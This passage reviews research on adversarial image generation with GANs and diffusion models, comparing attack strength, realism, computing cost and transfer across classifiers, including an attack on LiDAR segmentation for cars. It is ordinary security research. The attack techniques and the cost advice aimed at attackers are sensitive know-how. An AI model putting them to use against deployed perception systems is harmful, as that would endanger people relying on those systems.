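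*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis*, published in July 2026, tests guidance strength on LiDAR range images. LiDAR sensors on cars measure distances with laser pulses, and each pixel of a range image stores one distance. The attack targets a network that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on. The diffusion model generates each image from a map of the correct labels, and the attack guides the last 25 of its 50 sampling steps.

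The study measures damage by the relative fall in the target's mean intersection over union, a score for how well its predicted regions overlap with the correct ones. It measures realism with FRID, a version of FID for range images. The unattacked generated scenes have a FRID of 106.9.

| Guidance strength | Steering begins | Fall in target's score | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | halfway | 25.7% | 98.6 |
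| 6 | halfway | 46.8% | 108.6 |
| 10 | halfway | 64.2% | 136.1 |
| 6 | after a quarter | 53.6% | 123.2 |
| 10 | after three quarters | 50.5% | 117.2 |

By this measure, moderate guidance reduced realism almost not at all, while strong guidance reduced it considerably. Changing the starting point didn't avoid the trade-off. With the halfway start, interpolating between strengths 6 and 10 gives a FRID of about 119 for a 53.6% fall and about 114 for a 50.5% fall, both slightly better than the early and late starts achieved.

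The target scored only 9.19% on the generated scenes before the attack, so the percentages are drops from a very low starting point. FRID can also miss flaws in the attacked scenes, because it uses the features of a second segmentation network, which the attack also fools.

A perturbation attack designed for segmentation did much better on the same two measures, cutting the target's score by 91.6% with a FRID of 107.8. Guidance therefore doesn't always preserve realism better, at least when the attacker can inspect the target and realism is measured by FRID.

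### Securing the likeness before attacking

Jiang and colleagues start from a real photograph, so for them realism means staying close to it. The first stage of their two-stage method, Adversary Preferences Alignment, is ordinary diffusion training on that one photograph. The program repeatedly adds noise to the photograph's latent code and trains the extra weights to predict that noise. This tuning keeps the generated images close to the photograph, whereas Dunn and colleagues tuned weights to find new mistakes.

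The second stage searches for a latent code that fools the surrogate classifier. The search takes ten rounds, and no number in the code may change by more than 0.4. Another version keeps the latent code fixed and changes the numerical form of the text prompt.

The one-stage version that they built for comparison drops the extra weights and maximises

surrogate's loss − λ · distance between the original and final latent codes.

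The one-stage version gained realism only by lowering the attack's success rate. The two-stage version achieved a better combination of the two, which suggests that part of the apparent trade-off came from a poor search. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the order of the stages and how much from the extra weights, because the one-stage version had neither.

The next table uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate and gives average attack success on nine other classifiers. ACA is an earlier attack that also searches a diffusion model's latent code, but without the first stage.

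| Attack | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | Success on other classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACA | 0.37 | 0.61 | 59.49% |
| Two-stage, latent code, approximate gradient | 0.25 | 0.67 | 75.32% |
| Two-stage, latent code, full gradient | 0.23 | 0.69 | 88.02% |
| Two-stage, prompt | 0.09 | 0.82 | 62.08% |

The full-gradient latent version beats ACA in every column, so a better attack can be both stronger and closer to the original. Between the latent and prompt versions, the one that stays closer to the original has a success rate 26 percentage points lower against other models. But both fool the surrogate almost every time, with success rates of 99.7% and 99.5%. An attacker who can inspect the target could therefore choose the more faithful version with almost no loss in success rate.

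### What extra strength costs in more recent tests

Chen and colleagues measured the same attacks again in 2026 with FID. The full-gradient latent version scored 72.0, the worst of the unrestricted attacks they tested, and the approximate-gradient version scored 65.2. LPIPS and SSIM had ranked these two in the opposite order by a small margin. FID may be more sensitive than the similarity measures to some changes in Inception's features, or the difference may come from the choice of surrogates, because they averaged their success rates over many surrogates.

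For their own attack, the next table sets FID beside some of the accuracies given earlier:

| Queries per image and guidance | Accuracy left | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 360, none | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| 720, none | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| 725, towards the runner-up class, strength 1.5 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| 725, towards the runner-up class, strength 2.5 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

Doubling the queries cut accuracy by 9.2 percentage points with little loss of realism, raising FID by only 0.2. Adding guidance at strength 2.5 cut accuracy by another 6 points but reduced realism much more, raising FID by 7.8, because guidance draws features of another class.

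Realism fell no further against four adversarially trained classifiers, where 720 queries without guidance reduced accuracy to 9.6% at an FID of 59.2. These classifiers may be easy to fool when an attacker can query them directly, because they use older forms of adversarial training, at least some of which were designed mainly to resist examples transferred from other classifiers.

Human ratings were a stricter test of realism than FID in the study by Fazlija and colleagues. They attacked a more robust model, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained to resist perturbations of up to 4/255 per pixel, using three methods that recolour photographs and three that use diffusion models, including ACA. Each of 346 people rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

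An attack passed only if the ratings showed that real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2 on average. Failing to find a difference wasn't enough, because a small or careless study would then favour the attacker. None of the six attacks passed. The standard was demanding but reasonable, since it compared the altered photographs' ratings with those of real ones, which averaged only 0.92 in the test of the simplest recolouring attack.

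Two of the diffusion attacks that failed, ACA and DiffAttack, had FIDs of 64.8 and 65.4 in Chen and colleagues' tests, about 7 points above the unaltered photographs. The targets were different, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a rise of that size can accompany changes people notice. Chen and colleagues' unguided attack had an FID within 2 points of that of the unaltered photographs, which is promising for an attacker, but they didn't test whether people could tell its images from real ones.

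## Computing cost and transfer to other classifiers

Wang and colleagues' tuned GAN produces an image in about 0.2 milliseconds, while the slowest recent diffusion attack takes about two minutes. The GAN's time excludes tuning the generator, which can matter more than the time per image. Total computing time also depends on transfer, because an attacker can reuse an image that fools many classifiers instead of making a new one for each.

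### The claimed speed-up

Dunn and colleagues say that their method is 400 to 2,000 times more efficient than latent search. They counted passes through networks and did not time the attacks. The latent search used by Song and colleagues takes 100 to 500 steps, and each step needs four passes: forward through the generator and the classifier, then backward through both. Each image therefore takes 400 to 2,000 passes, compared with one forward pass for a tuned generator.

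The count excludes failed searches, and including them would make latent search look worse. It also excludes the pass through f that Dunn and colleagues used to discard images that didn't fool it. Counting that pass would halve the advantage. The tuning is also left out, and it is the largest omission.

On MNIST, tuning processed 4.5 million images in 45,000 steps of 100 images each. If processing one image takes about as much computation as one search step, the same computation is enough for 45,000 searches of 100 steps each, or 9,000 searches of 500 steps. Search is the better choice for an attacker who needs fewer examples than that.

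More generally, the speed-up for N examples is about

N · k / (4.5 million + N/4),

where k is the number of steps per search. The N/4 is the cost of generating the examples after tuning, since one pass is a quarter of a search step.

| Examples needed | Speed-up if k = 100 | Speed-up if k = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 1 million | 21 | 105 |
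| 18 million | 200 | 1,000 |

An attacker would need 18 million examples to get half of the claimed speed-up. Dunn and colleagues kept at most 2,000 images in their main untargeted attack on each classifier. Latent search could have produced those with roughly a fifth to a twentieth of the computation.

This estimate is rough because tuning also updates the discriminator, which adds computation to each step, but nine in ten steps don't use f, which reduces it. If half of all searches failed, the break-even point would fall by half.

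Shorter tuning changes the result much more. In the retraining experiment, each round used 5,000 tuning steps, equivalent to 1,000 to 5,000 searches, and produced 80,000 images. By the same count, tuning took 15 to 77 times less computation than searching for that many images would have, although nobody checked how many of the 80,000 kept their intended label. After only 40 steps, the classifier got nearly all of BigGAN's images wrong. Even with 1,000 images per step, that would equal 80 to 400 searches, but the images lost much of their realism.

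### Time and memory

Wang and colleagues timed the attacks on a small MNIST classifier, using one graphics processor. Their tuned generator made 1,000 adversarial digits in 0.2 seconds, while latent search took at least 2.5 minutes. The generator was therefore at least 750 times faster, which fits the range that Dunn and colleagues calculated, but this figure, like theirs, excludes tuning time. If tuning took an hour, latent search could make up to 24,000 digits in that time. PGD took 1.8 seconds, so a tuned generator saves little time against a classifier that small perturbations can fool.

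Diffusion attacks are far slower. Chen and colleagues timed several on the same processor, with ResNet-50 as the target or surrogate, and measured 10 to 115 seconds per image. At 115 seconds each, 1,000 images would take about 32 hours.

Some of this time is spent before the attack begins, preparing the diffusion model to reproduce a particular photograph. That is probably why doubling the query limit of Chen and colleagues' own attack from 360 to 720 raised its time only from 10.3 to 12.2 seconds. The attack also stops early at any step where it has fooled the target, so it may not have used all the extra queries.

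A tuned diffusion model would still need many denoising steps per image, so it would not have the speed advantage of a tuned GAN. Simple guidance adds only a forward and a backward pass through f to each step, and f is usually much smaller than the denoising network. Tuning would therefore require extra computation but save little time on each image.

Latent search in a diffusion model also needs a lot of memory if the gradient passes through every denoising step, because the program has to store the intermediate results. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, avoid this by running two linked copies of the latent code, p and q. Leaving out an extra mixing step, each denoising step computes

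p′ = a · p + b · e(q), then q′ = a · q + b · e(p′),

where e is the network's noise prediction and a and b are known constants. The program can undo the step exactly:

q = (q′ − b · e(p′))/a, then p = (p′ − b · e(q))/a.

The program can therefore recompute earlier results, so memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. This requires extra computation, since each step needs two noise predictions and the program has to repeat them during the backward pass. Pan and colleagues report that attacks generally work better when gradients pass through more steps, so lower memory use may also make latent search stronger.

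### Do the images fool other classifiers?

Song and colleagues tested transfer using digits they had generated to fool the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues. They used only digits that people had confirmed as showing the intended class. The table gives the error rates of five other classifiers on these digits.

| Classifier | Real digits | Latent search | Latent search with pixel noise |
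|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Raghunathan and colleagues' | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Kolter and Wong's | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

Every digit had fooled the original target, so most of the mistakes were specific to that network. Still, the other classifiers made about five to eleven times as many errors on these digits as on real ones. Adding noise increased transfer to four of the five. Some of that increase may not come from the search, because even random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel could cause errors in some of these classifiers.

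Dunn and colleagues tuned generators against six classifiers: Kolter and Wong's, four trained with another certified defence called MixTrain, and an undefended network. They made about 20,000 images against each classifier and tested them on the other five. Transfer rates ranged from 1.3% to 67.8%.

| Classifier shown the images | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolter and Wong's | 2.7% | 11.8% | 25.8% |
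| MixTrain A | 2.6% | 16.5% | 47.6% |
| MixTrain B | 2.6% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| MixTrain C | 1.3% | 5.9% | 13.3% |
| MixTrain D | 48.0% | 57.9% | 67.8% |
| Undefended | 1.7% | 7.6% | 16.8% |

Most of the variation comes from MixTrain D, which misclassified about half or more of the images regardless of which classifier they were made against. It may be bad at classifying GAN-generated digits in general. Its error rate on the untuned generator's output would show whether it is, but Dunn and colleagues don't report it.

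The classifier used for tuning also has a large effect on transfer. With MixTrain D excluded as a recipient, images made against MixTrain C fooled the other four classifiers 25% of the time on average, compared with 2% for images made against the undefended network. This is probably because a generator can fool an undefended network with small changes that don't affect other classifiers, but needs more substantial changes to fool a robust one.

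People saw the intended digit in 80% of the images made against Kolter and Wong's classifier, but MixTrain C returned the intended label for 91% of such images. If the remaining 20% had clearly shown other digits, MixTrain C should have disagreed with the intended label about 20% of the time. So ambiguous digits or careless answers probably caused some of the human disagreement. Wrong labels also can't explain why MixTrain D failed on 60.7% of the same generator's images.

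Neither experiment compares a tuned generator with latent search, but Wang and colleagues tested both methods on the same classifiers. They made images against one network and measured how often a network of a different design misclassified them. The defended classifiers in this table were trained on images altered by a single-step perturbation attack.

| Classifier shown the images | Latent search | AT-GAN | PGD |
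|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 23.8% | 65.3% | 97.5% |
| MNIST, defended | 20.8% | 24.6% | 6.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 39.2% | 58.0% | 84.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, defended | 34.0% | 22.7% | 27.6% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 9.6% | 63.7% | 18.3% |
| CelebA, defended | 31.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |

AT-GAN transferred much better than latent search to all three ordinary classifiers, but latent search did better on six of the nine defended ones. Those nine included six trained with other methods.

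AT-GAN's transfer rate, like PGD's, fell sharply against defended classifiers. This suggests that many of its images rely partly on faint patterns that ordinary networks share and that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. The penalty that keeps AT-GAN's images close to the original generator's would encourage such patterns. Latent search can only choose among images the generator already produces, so it may rely more on unusual shapes, which training on perturbations does little to correct. However, nobody checked the images' labels, and Wang and colleagues note that less realistic images may transfer better.

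Fitting a generator's weights to one classifier doesn't necessarily make its images transfer worse than those from latent search. Whether it does seems to depend on what the images exploit and on how the new classifier was trained.

### Overfitting to a surrogate

An attacker who optimises an image against a surrogate classifier risks overfitting to quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share.

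Suppose the surrogate classifier's gradient is c + d, where c is a direction that would fool most classifiers and d is specific to this one. If d is at right angles to c and three times as long, the attack mostly follows d, and the cosine of the angle between the gradient and c is 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. Averaging the gradients of nine surrogates leaves c unchanged but cuts the length of d to a third, provided their specific directions are unrelated. The cosine rises to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so much more of each step should transfer to a new classifier.

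Classifiers with similar designs probably share many quirks, so nine similar networks would help less against a very different one. When Jiang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 98.4% of the images from their strongest attack fooled the closely related ResNet-152, but only 63.8% fooled Swin-B, which has a different design called a transformer.

Averaging gradients over altered copies of the image works in a similar way with a single surrogate. Jiang and colleagues blend the finished image with estimates of it from earlier denoising steps, then randomly resize, pad and brighten the blends before averaging the gradients. Adding this to a basic version of their attack raised success on other classifiers from 48.3% to 62.4% and lowered success on the surrogate from 96.8% to 92.1%. We'd expect both changes if the attack had been overfitting to the surrogate.

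Pan and colleagues instead split the latent code into coarse and fine components and alter only the coarse ones, which mostly control overall structure. They reason that fine patterns depend more on a particular network's design. Coarse changes may also be more likely to alter the true label, so people would need to check the labels behind a higher transfer rate.

### Recent attacks on the same unseen classifiers

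The most useful recent comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who tested several diffusion attacks on the same eleven ImageNet classifiers. For attacks that need a surrogate, they averaged each classifier's accuracy over images made with other models. Dividing the time per image by the share of images that the classifiers got wrong gives a rough estimate of the time per successful adversarial image.

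| Attack | Method | Seconds per image | Accuracy left | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | latent search | 18.3 | 39.4% | 30 |
| ACA | latent search | 115.3 | 38.6% | 188 |
| NatADiff | guided sampling | 90.3 | 34.3% | 137 |
| Jiang and colleagues, approximate gradient | tuning to the photograph, then search with guidance | 87.3 | 28.0% | 121 |
| Jiang and colleagues, full gradient | same | 82.9 | 17.7% | 101 |
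| Chen and colleagues, up to 720 queries | search using the target's scores | 12.2 | 12.1% | 14 |

DiffAttack left the classifiers more accurate than any other attack in the table, but it took by far the least computing time per success among the attacks that need a surrogate. It therefore suits an attacker who can try many images and keep the ones that work, while the slower full-gradient attack is better for an attacker who has a single chance with a particular photograph. The times per success are approximate because the computing times are for one surrogate, the success rates are averages over several, and some of the original photographs were already misclassified.

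S²I-FGSM, a perturbation attack designed to transfer, was much faster than DiffAttack, taking 1.2 seconds per image. It reduced accuracy to 41.9%, almost the same as DiffAttack, but its images had visible noise and a much worse FID.

*TRAIL* tunes the generator's weights for each photograph to fool a classifier, which none of these attacks does. Xue and colleagues report that *TRAIL* fooled seven unseen classifiers more often on average than ACA and DiffAttack did, and took no more time. This is the best recent evidence that tuning can help transfer, although some of the gain may come from guidance.

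Rankings on ordinary classifiers may not hold for robust ones. When Jiang and colleagues attacked a more recent adversarially trained transformer through a surrogate, ACA succeeded 51.1% of the time, their approximate version 45.6% and their full-gradient version 42.1%, the reverse of the order on ordinary classifiers. As with AT-GAN, the attack that transferred best to ordinary networks had the largest drop in success rate against an adversarially trained one.

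### When each approach costs least

Tuning a GAN makes sense when someone can inspect the target classifier, expects it to stay the same and needs a very large number of examples. A developer testing a finished digit classifier with a million generated images could reduce computation by a factor of 21 to 105 by tuning a GAN instead of using latent search. For a few thousand images, latent search would require less computation.

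A fixed generator takes much less computation when there are many targets and few images for each. Searching it for ten images against each of 50 classifiers would take 50,000 to 250,000 steps. Tuning 50 generators for the full 45,000 steps each would process 225 million images, at least 900 times as much work. With a diffusion model, the attacker could also prepare each photograph once and reuse the result against every classifier, since that preparation usually doesn't involve the target. An attacker who can't inspect the targets could use even less computation by making one set of images against several surrogates and trying it on every target.

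When the target classifier keeps changing, the choice depends on how many images the attacker needs before the next change. With tuning as short as in the retraining experiment, the break-even point is 1,000 to 5,000 images per version of the classifier. A defender generating tens of thousands of training images each round would be well above that range. An attacker who needs only one working image would be far below it and should first try old images on the new version, which takes one forward pass or query per image, and search again only if they all fail.
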